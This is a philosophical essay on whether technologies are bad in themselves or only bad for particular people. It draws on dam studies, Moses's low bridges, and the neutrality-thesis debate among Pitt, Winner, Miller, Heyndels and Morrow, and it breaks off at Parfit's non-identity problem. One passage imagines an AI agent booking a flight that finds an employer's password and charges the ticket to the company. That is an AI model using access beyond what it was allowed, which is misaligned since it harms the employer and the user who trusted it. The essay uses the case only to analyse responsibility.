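# Is a technology bad in itself, or bad for someone? Objective and person-relative assessment

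## What does it mean to call a technology bad?

People have long argued about whether technologies such as firearms, nuclear power, large dams, and now artificial intelligence are bad. The question belongs partly to the ethics of technology and partly to value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what "good" and "bad" mean and which things are good or bad. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many people a technology feeds or kills. Some of it arises because people use "bad" to make several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

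Large dams are a convenient first example because their gains and losses fall in different places. A typical Indian irrigation dam is an earth wall across a river valley. Canals carry the water that collects behind it downhill to farmland, sometimes across several districts. The land behind the wall is flooded, and the people who lived there have to move. An average dam displaces about 13,000 people by one estimate and more than 31,000 by another. Officials also tend to restrict water use upstream, especially in dry years, so that the reservoir fills.

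In *Dams*, the economists Duflo and Pande (2007) measured the effects of large dams in India, which has more than 4,000 of them. In the district where a dam stood, farm output showed no reliable change, harvests varied more with rainfall, and rural poverty rose by 0.77 percent for each dam. Farm output rose downstream, but each dam lowered poverty in a downstream district by only about 0.15 percent.

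### Four claims in one word

An engineer might call a dam bad because it leaks, or because it sits too low for gravity to carry water to the fields. The engineer is judging it as a dam. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2025) uses a hammer to show what such judgments rest on. A good hammer, she writes, must be heavy enough to drive a nail but light enough for a person to swing with some dexterity, and it would be useless to a fish. So the standard for hammers refers to a user with arms and hands. If the same is true of dams, the standard for a good dam refers to the people who want the water, and a dam can fully meet that standard and still flood someone's village.

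The villager is complaining that the dam is bad *for someone*, meaning that it makes a particular person's or animal's life go worse than it otherwise would have. If water seeping from the reservoir makes a farmer's soil salty, the dam is bad for that farmer, no matter how well the farmers downstream are doing.

People may also mean that a dam leads to bad results, which philosophers call instrumental badness. Money, similarly, is instrumentally good because of the things it can buy. Claims about instrumental badness have to be checked one effect at a time. Duflo and Pande, for instance, found no increase in malaria near dams in district health data, even though reservoirs give mosquitoes a place to breed. A dam usually has both good and bad results, so knowing the bad ones isn't enough to decide whether to build it.

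The most ambitious claim is that a dam is bad *overall*. Philosophers call this "bad simpliciter", meaning that the world is worse for having the dam, without specifying for whom. People usually want to know this, but it is much harder to establish than it sounds. In the working paper behind their study, Duflo and Pande concluded that India's large dams were a marginally cost-effective investment but had, in aggregate, increased poverty. Both are overall measures of a sort, but they differ because a return on investment counts a rupee's worth of extra crops the same whoever grows it, while a poverty rate depends only on who falls below the line.

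Whether a technology is judged good or bad can depend on which effects are counted. In *The Growth Tide*, Yan, Wang and Huang (2025) studied the Three Gorges dam in China. The return was minus 65.5 percent when they counted only revenue from electricity, but plus 322.3 percent when they added the growth the dam brought to the surrounding region. The gains were uneven, with income per head rising by 13.8 percent in downstream counties and hardly at all upstream.

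### Relative to whom?

When a technology helps some people and harms others, people often say that good and bad are "relative". That may be so, but a verdict can be relative to the person affected, the person acting or the person judging. These are easy to confuse because English uses the same phrase, "good for", for all of them. Fletcher (2012), in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, gives the sentence "It would be good for X to run the department." The speaker may mean that X would benefit, or that things in general would go better with X in charge, even though the job would make X miserable.

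The villager's complaint is an example of relativity to the person *affected*. The dam is bad for the farmer upstream and good for the farmer downstream. These statements don't contradict each other, just as "the shop is near my house" doesn't contradict "the shop is far from yours".

Relativity to the person *acting* concerns reasons. Cullity points out in *Neutral and Relative Value* that if someone has promised to collect a friend from work, the promise is a reason for that person to do it, whereas the fact that bugging a phone would violate someone's privacy is a reason for everybody not to. Philosophers call the promise an agent-relative reason because it refers back to the agent. Similarly, an official who has promised villagers that their valley will stay dry has a reason not to flood it that a colleague who made no promise lacks. Many people think there is also a more general agent-relative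 reason not to cause harm oneself. It would explain why most of us believe that a person should not commit one murder even to stop two other people from committing one each.

Attitudes can be relative in a similar way. Cullity imagines two parents whose children compete for one job. It makes sense for the winner's parent to celebrate and for the other parent to be disappointed, and neither is making a mistake. The celebrating parent doesn't have to gain anything, because, as Fletcher observes, a child's happiness can matter specially to a parent without itself being good for the parent.

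An assessment can also be relative to the person *judging*. Someone who says the dam is "bad in the eyes of the villagers" may mean only that the villagers think it is bad. Their belief may well be about the world in general, and it may be false. Some philosophers go further and hold that whether a verdict is true, and not just whether someone believes it, can depend on who is judging. This view is relativism proper, and it needs its own arguments because it does not follow from the fact that a technology helps some people and hurts others.

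Whether something is bad can depend on whom it affects and still be an objective matter. Peanuts, for example, are bad for someone with a peanut allergy but harmless to most other people. A claim is objective, in the sense that matters here, when its truth doesn't depend on what the person judging it thinks. The claim that peanuts are bad for an allergic person is objective in this sense, because they would harm her even if she believed they were safe.

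Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turned this thought into a theory. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated. Milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton asks us to imagine Lonnie-Plus, the same man with full information and faultless practical reasoning, and to ask what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position. He would want himself to want clear fluids. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation, rather than the adviser's choice, make the fluids good for him, and these facts also explain that choice. They are relational, since they concern what suits one particular man, but on Railton's view they are objective in the same sense as facts about stones.

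Railton concedes that, on this theory, some people might turn out to have objective interests in things the rest of us find repulsive. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, doubts that "good for" is a useful evaluative idea, arguing that it either describes some natural fact about a person or reduces to what is simply good. The peanut example doesn't depend on who is right, because on any of these views there is a fact about what the peanut will do to her. Likewise, an upstream farmer might cheer at the opening of a dam, lose a harvest in the next drought because of the limits on pumping, and turn out to have been wrong about his own interests.

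### From "bad for" to "bad overall"

Suppose we knew everyone a dam is bad for, and how bad it is for each of them. We would still need a way to judge whether the dam is bad overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes two simple ways to do this.

One account, the standpoint account, holds that something is good for Jack if it is good from his point of view, and good overall if it is good from a more general point of view, sometimes called the point of view of the universe. This fits the way people talk about "stepping back" from their own interests to look at the whole. But it is hard to say what a point of view is if both Jack and the universe have one, because Jack has experiences and concerns and the universe, as far as anyone knows, does not.

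The other is the summing account, on which the overall verdict is the sum of what is good or bad for each person. It fits naturally with cost-benefit analysis, and Duflo and Pande make a similar calculation. Between 1973 and 1999, the average Indian district acquired five dams of its own, each of which raised poverty there by 0.77 percent, and ten upstream, each of which lowered it by 0.15 percent. Together, the dams left poverty in the average district about 2.35 percent higher.

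Korsgaard objects to treating such totals as a measure of what is better. Suppose Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness, and moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella, who loves it, would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total would rise from 12 to 14. The new arrangement would be better for Bella and worse for Adam, but no one would enjoy the combined 14. If everything good has to be good for someone, as Korsgaard believes, then the higher total does not by itself make the new arrangement better.

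Someone who defends adding up gains and losses may reply that the total can be good without being good for anybody. This position is coherent, but it gives up on deriving the overall verdict solely from what is good and bad for individuals. There is a large literature on whether any rule for combining gains and losses escapes the objection.

### Worse than what?

All of these verdicts require measuring gains and losses against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the technology. People often use the past instead because it is easier to observe, but this can mislead them badly. Duflo and Pande estimate that India's dams may have set back the reduction in rural poverty by as much as a tenth. Yet rural poverty fell by 23 percent over the years in which the average district acquired its dams, so someone comparing 1973 with 1999 might credit the dams with the decline.

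Nobody can observe an India that built no dams, so the baseline always has to be partly estimated, and the two economists used geography to do this. Irrigation dams work best where a river slopes gently, because water won't flow to the fields on flat ground and wears away the canals on steep ground. Differences in river slope therefore make some districts more likely to have dams than others in the same state, for reasons that have little to do with how rich or well governed they are. Comparing districts on that basis gives an estimate of the effects of the dams themselves.

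The method is clever but fragile for poverty, because data were available for only five years. When the study allowed for the possibility that districts suited to dams were already on a different path, its estimate for a dam's own district dropped from 0.77 to 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. The study also could not capture benefits spread thinly over a whole state. Its poverty figures are best read as serious estimates that could change.

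Asking what would have happened otherwise raises a deeper problem. Suppose a neighbouring authority would have flooded the same valley a month later if the dam had not been built. The villagers would have lost their homes anyway, so by strict comparison the dam did them almost no harm. Most people find this hard to believe. Philosophers call it the preemption problem, and it has led some of them to look for a different account of harm. The comparison still helps someone deciding whether to build, though, because it shows what difference building will make.

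In some cases, the person does not exist in the baseline. A dam that displaces tens of thousands of people changes who meets whom, and so eventually which children are born. A child who would never have existed without the dam cannot easily be worse off because of it. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* compares two families of views that disagree about such cases. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In Parfit's narrow form of this view, as the EA Forum's *Person-affecting views* defines it, the outcome has to be bad for people who exist in that outcome, including people not yet born today. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person.

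### What bears the badness, who counts, and who decides

Measuring the harm accurately does not tell us what to blame for it. Corbi, Falco and Uberti (2026), in *Dams and Rural Conflict*, found that building hydropower dams in Brazil set off land invasions, water disputes and killings. The violence peaked during construction and died away once the dams were running, and it occurred only where property rights were weak and the displacement hit vulnerable smallholders. They attribute it to the process of displacement rather than to the dam. In India, a dam raised poverty in its own district only about half as much where landlords had not controlled the land tax in colonial times as where they had. These findings suggest that the way governments build dams may be what is bad, although a reservoir has to flood some land however property law is reformed. The badness could therefore belong to the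 object, its use, or the institutions around it.

It is also unclear whose losses count. India's 1894 law on taking land for public purposes provides for cash compensation, but in practice the authorities have typically not recognised the claims of landless people or those without formal title. A tally of losses based on compensation records will omit these people, as well as animals and everyone not yet born.

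Another question is who decides. In 1948 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru told people whom the Hirakud dam was displacing, "If you are to suffer, you should suffer in the interest of the country." He may have been right about the country's interest, but the villagers could still have asked why the choice was his to make.

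## Can a technology itself be bad, or only its uses?

Corbi and colleagues blamed the killings around Brazil's new dams on the way people lost their land, not on the dams. Many engineers would similarly say that only the uses of any technology are morally good or bad, never the technology itself. Philosophers call this view the neutrality thesis. For example, a murderer can kill with the same knife that a nurse uses to peel an orange.

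The view that only a technology's uses can be bad is appealing partly because it makes clear who is to blame. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, recalls that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, claimed at the Nuremberg trials to have handled only technical matters. Speer later admitted to exploiting technicians who had no scruples about their work because technology seemed morally neutral. Defenders of the view answer that people who reject it can also make excuses, by blaming the machine. Since people can use either view to make bad excuses, we can't decide which view is true by looking at the excuses.

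### Looking for the value in the object

The fullest defence of the view that technologies contain no values is the philosopher Joseph Pitt's 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Pitt holds that a value is someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, and that it motivates people to act. Objects such as bricks can't endorse anything, so they can't have values. He challenges anyone who thinks an architect has built a value into a road bridge to point to it. The drawings specify the height of the arch and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks one number as a value and the other as ordinary engineering. Nor does the value have a colour or weight that would let anyone find it in the finished bridge.

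As Miller lays out the argument, an artefact (an object that people make for a purpose) contains a value in an interesting sense only if we can identify the value by examining the artefact. We can't do that, so artefacts either contain no values or contain them only trivially. The argument allows for the trivial sense because every decision involves values. For example, an engineer who adopts a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings has to decide how sure to be that it is safe, which means weighing money against lives. Pitt thinks this is true of decisions in general and isn't special to technology.

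Pitt also points out that people see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees a step towards a professional career. People also often use objects in ways their makers did not plan. In *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt (2004) discusses the claim that the contraceptive pill embodies women's control over childbearing. According to Pitt, a Catholic researcher developed it to regulate the cycles of women who were struggling to conceive, so that they would have more children. If the pill carried its maker's values, they would be the opposite of those its admirers see in it. Pitt advises asking a woman why she takes it.

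The example of the birth control pill is good evidence against the idea that a maker's intentions determine what an object stands for. It is weaker evidence that the object itself is neutral, because the pill lets women avoid pregnancy whatever its developer wanted.

### Bridges, harvesters and bombs

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) argues that a technology's design can settle a political question before anyone uses it. Its famous example is a group of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Robert Moses, the official who built them, supposedly made them too low for twelve-foot buses so that poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, could not easily get to his new park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

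Historians still dispute the story of Robert Moses's low bridges. Joerges's *Do Politics have Artefacts* (1999) called it counterfactual, and Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* summarises the reason, which is that all parkways of the period had low bridges. The historian Thomas Campanella then compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, or about nine feet, but also reports Campanella's observation that the early American parkways banned buses anyway, to keep the roads attractive. A Manhattan Institute article quotes the historian Ken Jackson as saying that the landscape architect in charge attributed the low height to cost. The article adds that a bus company ran several daily routes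 to Jones Beach in 1937.

So the bridges were unusually low, but the reason is uncertain, and buses did reach the beach by other roads. If a ban already kept buses off the parkways, the low bridges still mattered because they made the exclusion harder to reverse, since raising two hundred bridges takes much longer than repealing a ban.

The story doesn't have to be true for the philosophical argument to work. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* contain values, so a merely possible case would refute him. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, repeats the story but adds that, whatever we think of the bridges, they can lead us to look for other cases. But Pitt can answer that even if Moses had done exactly what Caro describes, the racism would have been in Moses. If bus makers had responded by selling lower buses, the same bridges would not have kept anyone out.

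Another of Winner's examples is harder to answer in this way because nobody in it intended harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine was bad for many farm workers and small growers.

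Winner makes the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular form of power. In his view, an atom bomb needs a rigid, centralised chain of command, even in a democracy, whereas solar power may merely fit well with local control. The claim about the bomb is plausible, but it depends on people wanting to stop the wrong person from setting it off, because a bomb can explode without a chain of command.

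### Identifying values by their function

Miller accepts Pitt's challenge to find the values and offers a test. An object embodies a value if it has a function that involves the value, performing that function well requires certain physical features, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. City benches with high bars between the seats are an example, since the bars stop homeless people from lying down. Miller takes another example from the philosopher Eric Katz. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps had extra chambers for speed, and they mixed the ashes of different people, which no ordinary crematorium would do.

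The test depends mostly on the requirement that there be no other justification. If the bars also help older people stand up, the bench may not pass. Miller intends the test only as a sufficient condition, so an object that fails it might still embody a value.

Values still depend on people, and in particular on the setting in which people use a thing. Miller says that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, and would still be neutral if it drifted into the hands of aliens whom it couldn't harm. But depending on people doesn't make values a matter of opinion. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share certain beliefs, yet someone who thinks it is worth ten is mistaken. In that sense, an artefact's physical features can place it, as Miller puts it, inside the moral order.

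Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last, so the choices built into them are usually harder to reverse than ordinary decisions. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people. Changing it now would mean digging much of it up, so a choice planners made generations ago still excludes people, whatever today's New Yorkers believe.

Miller goes too far, though, in arguing that survivors in an imagined world overrun by zombies still shouldn't defend themselves with death camps, because the camps are inherently evil. On Miller's own account, the values in an object depend on its setting, and that world is a very different setting from ours.

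Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that the neutrality thesis is false but thinks Miller's arguments leave its defenders a way out. They can grant that a "danger" sign needs metal and paint, and still insist that the metal and paint themselves are neutral with regard to anyone's safety. Heyndels replies that a sign isn't just metal and paint. A physical description can include a hammer's mass and shape but not the fact that it is broken, because "broken" refers to what a hammer is for. To describe something as an artefact, we have to mention its function and its makers' intentions. Pitt finds no value in the bricks because he describes them in purely physical terms, which also leave out the fact that they form a bridge.

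Researchers can investigate an artefact's function. Historians who argue about Moses's bridges, for example, use documents and measurements to try to establish what he meant them to do. Later users can also give an object a new function, as they did with dynamite, which by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend for killing people. According to Heyndels, an artefact embodies a bad value when its makers and most of its users intend something bad. If most later use is good, the value can change.

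Nobody intended some harmful functions. In 2009 two people posted a video in which a Hewlett-Packard camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. The camera fails Miller's test because its makers built no special feature to do this. Heyndels can still count it because it contributes to an existing inequality.

A defender of Pitt will say that the historian discovers a fact about Moses and that the video shows carelessness at Hewlett-Packard. Heyndels accepts much of this, writing that the values in artefacts come from human action or from a culpable lack of awareness. The narrower disagreement that remains is whether values that come from people can also belong to the object, as the five-dollar bill suggests they can.

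Another, weaker thesis is that artefacts do embody values, but that these always conflict and cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up the values, or that they would always sum to zero. An essay published by OEB compares such neutrality to a ball held still by opposing forces, which rolls as soon as one of them grows.

### How decent people can produce a bad result

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, asks who is at fault when a technology turns out badly and avoids the question of where values are. In Morrow's version of the thesis, inventing a technology T can do more harm than good only if people have "vicious" T-relevant preferences, or if users with "minimally decent" ones act out of ignorance. The conditions for doing more good than harm are the same, with "vicious" and "minimally decent" swapped.

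A preference is T-relevant if it affects whether or how someone uses T. For example, wanting to stay dry affects the use of an umbrella. A preference is vicious if we could rightly condemn a person just for having it, like a wish to hurt the innocent. Every other preference is minimally decent, including many that reflect ordinary human failings.

This version is hard to refute. If a technology does harm on balance, either its users knew it would, in which case they seem to have wanted something bad, or they didn't, in which case we can blame their ignorance. Even the Nazi gas chambers count as neutral on this view, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences.

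In reply, Morrow first notes that inventions reduce the money, time or effort needed to do things. A theatre lover who lives three hours from New York might settle for local plays until a fast train cuts the journey to one hour, then start going to New York instead, even though her tastes haven't changed. Such changes are usually harmless, but Morrow uses fishing to show how they can go wrong. The steps are easier to follow with some invented figures.

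Suppose ten boats share a bay, and each earns $50,000 a year from a modest catch. Any skipper could land extra fish worth $10,000, but hauling them in by hand would cost $12,000 in wages. Each boat that overfishes also thins the stock, which lowers future catches by $20,000, or $2,000 for each of the ten boats. A skipper who overfished would gain $10,000 but lose $14,000 in wages and future catches, so nobody does.

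Then someone invents a powered winch that cuts the cost of hauling from $12,000 to $3,000. Overfishing now leaves a skipper $5,000 better off ($10,000 − $3,000 − $2,000), however many others do it. All ten buy winches. Each boat makes $7,000 on its extra fish but loses $20,000 from the damage all ten do to the stock, so its income falls from $50,000 to $37,000. If one skipper stopped overfishing while the others continued, his income would fall to $32,000, because the other nine boats would still cost him $18,000.

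Everyone in the bay may know these figures, so ignorance isn't the cause, and nobody wants to hurt anyone. The skippers want to earn a living, as they did before, and only the winch has changed. Together they are $130,000 worse off, so the invention has done harm on balance unless the people who buy the fish gain more than that. Morrow sees the same structure in nuclear arms races, which no country can end alone.

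An essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. Morrow answers that morality doesn't oblige people to keep sacrificing their own interests, and that a failing nearly everyone shares is part of the world in which technologies are used. Blaming that failing for the result would be like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on our susceptibility to poison.

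The objection has some force in the bay as described, because a skipper who stopped would give up $5,000 and save the other nine boats $18,000 between them. But suppose the stock can recover only if at least four boats stop. Then a skipper who stops alone gives up $7,000 and helps nobody. We might blame him for voting against a quota, but hardly for fishing until there is one. This is enough for Morrow's case, because it needs only one technology that does harm without vice or ignorance.

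Morrow makes a similar argument about impatience. Television offers more pleasure tonight than practising an instrument, so people who care too much about tonight will watch it, even if practising would have given them a better life.

### A knife, a nerve agent and a speed bump

The five positions give different verdicts on simple objects. The table applies each of them to three.

| Position | Knife | Nerve agent | Speed bump |
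|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Neutral | Neutral; the evil is in the people who make and use it | Neutral; the concern for safety is the council's |
| Winner | Fits almost any society | Needs guarded stores and strict command | Settles a dispute between drivers and residents |
| Miller | A sharp edge has many justifications, so the test finds no moral value | Embodies a bad value if only killing people explains its design | Embodies safety, since only slowing cars explains the hump |
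| Heyndels | Depends on what makers and most users intend | Bad, where both intend killing | Good, where it protects people as intended |
| Morrow | Harmful on balance only through vice or ignorance, unless decent people start carrying knives for fear of each other | The same, unless decent governments stockpile it for fear of each other | Can draw good behaviour out of selfish drivers |

The knife is the best example for the thesis that all technologies are neutral. People who reject the thesis can accept that knives are neutral, because they need only one artefact that isn't neutral to refute it.

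Calling a nerve agent "neutral" means very little. Laboratories use small amounts to test gas masks and antidotes, and the first nerve agent, tabun, came out of German insecticide research in the 1930s. But calling a stockpile of artillery shells filled with tabun neutral means only that somebody has to fire them, and a government could accept that and still ban the shells.

The speed bump raises a different problem for Pitt, because drivers don't use it to do anything. The council decided to install it, perhaps years ago, and it has slowed every car since, including ambulances. Even a driver who cares nothing for pedestrians will brake to protect the suspension. The IEET essay observes that if technologies can tilt people towards bad results, they can also tilt them towards good ones, for example by making it easier to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. Read literally, Morrow's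 thesis still holds for the selfish driver, because the council presumably had decent reasons for installing the bump, but the driver's own values no longer explain the good behaviour.

### When no user chooses the step

In all these cases, a person decides to fire the shell or install the bump. The 2017 IEET essay suggested that the neutrality thesis would lose its appeal once machines had their own preferences and acted on them, and judged that this was close. People now give AI agents a goal and let them choose the steps. If a man asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome, it might find his employer's password in an old file and charge the ticket to the company, even though neither he nor the developer chose that.

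Pitt's slogan about machines was "You choose to use this machine to commit that act." Here someone chose to use the machine without choosing the act. A defender of Pitt can place the choice earlier, with the man who delegated the task and the company that trained the system. The blame may well belong with them, but that doesn't make the agent neutral. If a dog bites a child, we can hold the owner responsible and also say that the dog is dangerous. Heyndels makes a similar point about artefacts in general, that saying they carry values doesn't shift responsibility from people to things.

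Morrow's version of the thesis can handle this case more easily, because the man and the developer both acted out of ignorance. The IEET essay objects that this makes neutrality too easy to establish, and proposes that only *blameworthy* ignorance should count. Under that rule, if the developer tested the AI agent carefully and the man had no warning, neither is to blame for not knowing. No human failing then explains the theft, so the explanation has to mention what the agent tends to do.

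An engineer can answer Pitt's demand that we point to the value by running the agent a thousand times with a password within reach and counting how often it takes the password. We learn about people's values in roughly the same way, by observing their behavior rather than examining their brains. The engineer can't find honesty in a list of the agent's billions of numerical parameters, any more than in the drawings of a bridge.

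Whether such a tendency is a value depends on the definition. If a value is an endorsement, as Pitt says, an agent has values only if it can endorse things, and whether it can is disputed. Miller defines a value more broadly, as any basis for ranking states of affairs. An agent that compares several plans and picks one has such a basis, whether or not it is conscious. For systems like this, the neutrality thesis therefore holds only if having values requires a mind and the systems lack one. Even without minds, some agents would still be more likely than others to steal the password.

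### A fact about the thing, but not about the thing alone

In the most defensible sense, a technology is itself bad if it is disposed to cause harm when certain people use it under certain conditions. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and fragility is one example. Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Its fragility is a fact about the glass, but we can only explain it by describing what would happen if someone did drop it.

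The harm a technology does depends a great deal on who uses it. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually have pulled the trigger. The conditions of use matter just as much. The winch would have been harmless in a bay with an enforced quota, and an AI system that is safe behind its developer's controls may not be safe once anyone can download and alter it.

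The claim that a technology is bad can be objective in the same way as the claim that peanuts are bad for someone with an allergy. But its truth always depends on the people involved, so the complaint that a technology is bad "in itself" is incomplete until we know who uses it, under what rules, and who gets hurt.

Morrow doesn't conclude that society should hold inventors liable for everything their inventions lead to. A technology's long-term effects are very hard to predict, and few engineers would build anything new if they faced punishment for uses they couldn't have imagined. Comparing two designs is often easier. Morrow imagines a website with information about political candidates. Given the same information and the same voters, a version that is hard to use will attract mainly well-funded interest groups, while an easy one will also attract some ordinary voters.

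## Can a technology be bad if it is bad for no one?

Suppose a dam puts a beautiful, remote gorge under sixty metres of water. Nobody lives there or has ever visited, and the few animals move uphill without much trouble. Many people feel that something bad has happened, but it is hard to say whom it was bad for. If a technology can be bad only by making someone's life worse, then flooding the gorge wasn't bad.

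If losing the gorge is bad for no one, a person-affecting view implies that the world is no worse without it, whereas an impersonal view allows us to say that it is worse. We could accept either answer in this case. It is harder to be indifferent between them when a technology kills people who would never have existed without it, or leaves nobody alive to be worse off.

### Why everything good might be good for someone

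Korsgaard believes that everything good is good because it is good for someone, meaning mainly a person or an animal. On her account, value began with life. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she applies her view to animals, for whom things can also go well or badly.

Tools are the easiest case for her because, as with the hammer, the standard for a good tool refers to its user. She describes tools as prosthetic devices, which are good for people because they make people more effective. People in jobs are similar, since a good mechanic is good for those whose machines he repairs. By this standard, a perfectly engineered machine would not be a good machine if no creature could ever use or benefit from it.

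Making people more effective isn't always good for them, though. A machine that rolls cigarettes helps a smoker do what he is trying to do, but may shorten his life. And some things that are good for one person are not worth encouraging. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who wants to work as an assassin, as Korsgaard says, but nobody else has to help him acquire them.

For this reason she also uses "good" without adding "for someone", and calls this "just-plain-good". We need the idea because we have to decide which ends to pursue. Calling something just-plain-good means we have decided it is worth bringing about or protecting, as long as we can do so by acting rightly. Everything just-plain-good is still good for someone, but the assassin's steady aim is good for someone without being just-plain-good.

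She directs much of her case against G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped this debate. Moore thought that goodness was the same for everybody. He claimed that if we say something is good for a woman, we can mean only that it is good and she has it, or that it is good that she has it.

Korsgaard finds both readings hopeless. If carrots were good in themselves, and therefore good for whoever had one, a carrot would be good for a cat. But carrots are good for rabbits because of what rabbits need, and friendship is good for people but generally not for tortoises for the same sort of reason. She thinks the other reading gets the explanation backwards, because the natural answer to why it is good that a woman has friends is that friends are good for her.

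These are good points about carrots and friends, but someone could accept them all and still think the gorge was good in a different way, without being good for anybody.

### A beautiful world with nobody in it

Moore asked us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and then the ugliest, which he pictured as one heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen or will ever see either world. Moore thought it would still not be irrational to think it better that the beautiful one should exist. If he was right, one thing can be better than another without being better for anyone.

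But we can't imagine the beautiful world without picturing it, which introduces a viewer who enjoys it. Later in the same book, Moore himself treated the value of unseen beauty as tiny compared with that of people enjoying beautiful things, and in *Ethics* (1912) he doubted that anything could be good in itself without containing some consciousness.

Piller (2014), in *What Is Goodness Good For?*, quotes a remark by the philosopher John Taurek that may explain why the gorge example is persuasive. We would mind a person losing an arm because he would miss it, but we would mind Michelangelo's *Pietà* losing an arm for some other reason, since a statue can't miss anything. Our regret about the gorge may be like our regret about the statue, in which case it is about what we have lost.

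Korsgaard (1983) argued that something can be worth valuing for its own sake even though it is good only because people take an interest in it. A conservationist could therefore defend the gorge for its own sake, not merely as a means of entertaining hikers, and still agree that gorges would have no value in a universe where nobody could care about them.

### Kraut's case against absolute goodness

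In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), the philosopher Richard Kraut rejects the idea that something can be good, full stop. He accepts that the phrase makes sense but compares it to "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once believed burning released. He thinks that neither term refers to anything and that we can explain everything without them.

One of Kraut's arguments is that absolute badness would count the same harm twice. Smoking is bad for a smoker because of the pain and illness it causes. If pain were also bad absolutely, the smoker would have a second reason to quit, but there seems to be only one. Kraut concludes that absolute badness never gives anyone a reason to do anything, and that the best explanation for this is that absolute badness does not exist.

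*In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland, 2015) convincingly answers the objection that calling something "bad" gives no extra reason to avoid it. If a medicine is the best because it is the safest and most effective, being "the best" is not a third reason to take it, because it only sums up the other two. Similarly, "bad for you" isn't a reason to stop smoking beyond the pain and the illness. So if giving no extra reason counted against "bad", it would count against "bad for" as well.

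Kraut also finds absolute goodness inhumane. He describes a mathematician who teaches her son mathematics because she wants the subject to flourish, and doesn't care whether he will enjoy it or benefit from it. Most of us would find her chilly. But as Hurka replies, a believer in absolute goodness can agree, because they can hold that her son's enjoyment is a much greater good than one more person knowing some mathematics. Her mistake is in what she values, and using a different word for it wouldn't correct that mistake.

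### What does the "for" add?

Hurka reverses Kraut's charge and argues that "good for" is the redundant idea. He compares two moral theories on which we should promote what is good. On the first, only what is good for individuals is good, and only pleasure is good for individuals. On the second, only pleasure is good. Both theories imply that we should promote pleasure, so he asks what "good for" adds to the first.

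The "for" in "good for a woman" might mean that the good thing has to be related to her somehow, perhaps by satisfying her wants or suiting her nature. Hurka agrees but points out that plain goodness can rest on relations too. Knowledge, for example, involves a match between a belief and the world. Alternatively, the goodness itself might be *for* her, whatever it rests on. Hurka finds no clear meaning in this once we set aside what she wants, what she believes and what reasons people have.

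He adds that people who use only "good for" cannot settle conflicts of interest. If one act is better for Ann and another is better for Ben, we need a neutral sense of "better" to choose between them. Korsgaard can resolve some of these conflicts without one. She refuses to add up gains across people, but she compares what is at stake for each, so a person whose life needs saving has a stronger claim than one who would enjoy some chocolate. Piller allows that one situation is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Hurka would probably reply that if we say everybody has more reason to prefer one outcome, we have already called it better in the neutral sense.

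A simpler argument is that people often call things good without meaning good for someone. Cosker-Rowland gives the example of the British government's pardon of the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing had been dead for almost sixty years, so the pardon was hardly good for him, yet it made sense to call it good. In another example, a rainforest's survival would benefit only an evil man whom nobody cares about, but we are supposed to agree that we would still have reason to hope it survives. This example is less persuasive because the rainforest's survival would also benefit the animals living there.

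In *On Having a Good*, Korsgaard (2014) asks why we would use the same word for two independent kinds of goodness, being good for someone and being good full stop. Cosker-Rowland plausibly answers that in both cases somebody has a reason to respond favourably. People who care about a woman have a reason to want what is good for her, and everyone has a reason to want what is good full stop. This shows that the idea of something being good full stop is coherent, but not that any particular thing, such as a gorge, is good in that way.

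So far the two sides can describe most cases equally well in their own terms. They are harder to reconcile when an outcome looks terrible but nobody's life has gone worse than it otherwise would have.

### The Risky Policy

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Probably very few could, since railways and cars, like large dams, changed who met whom.

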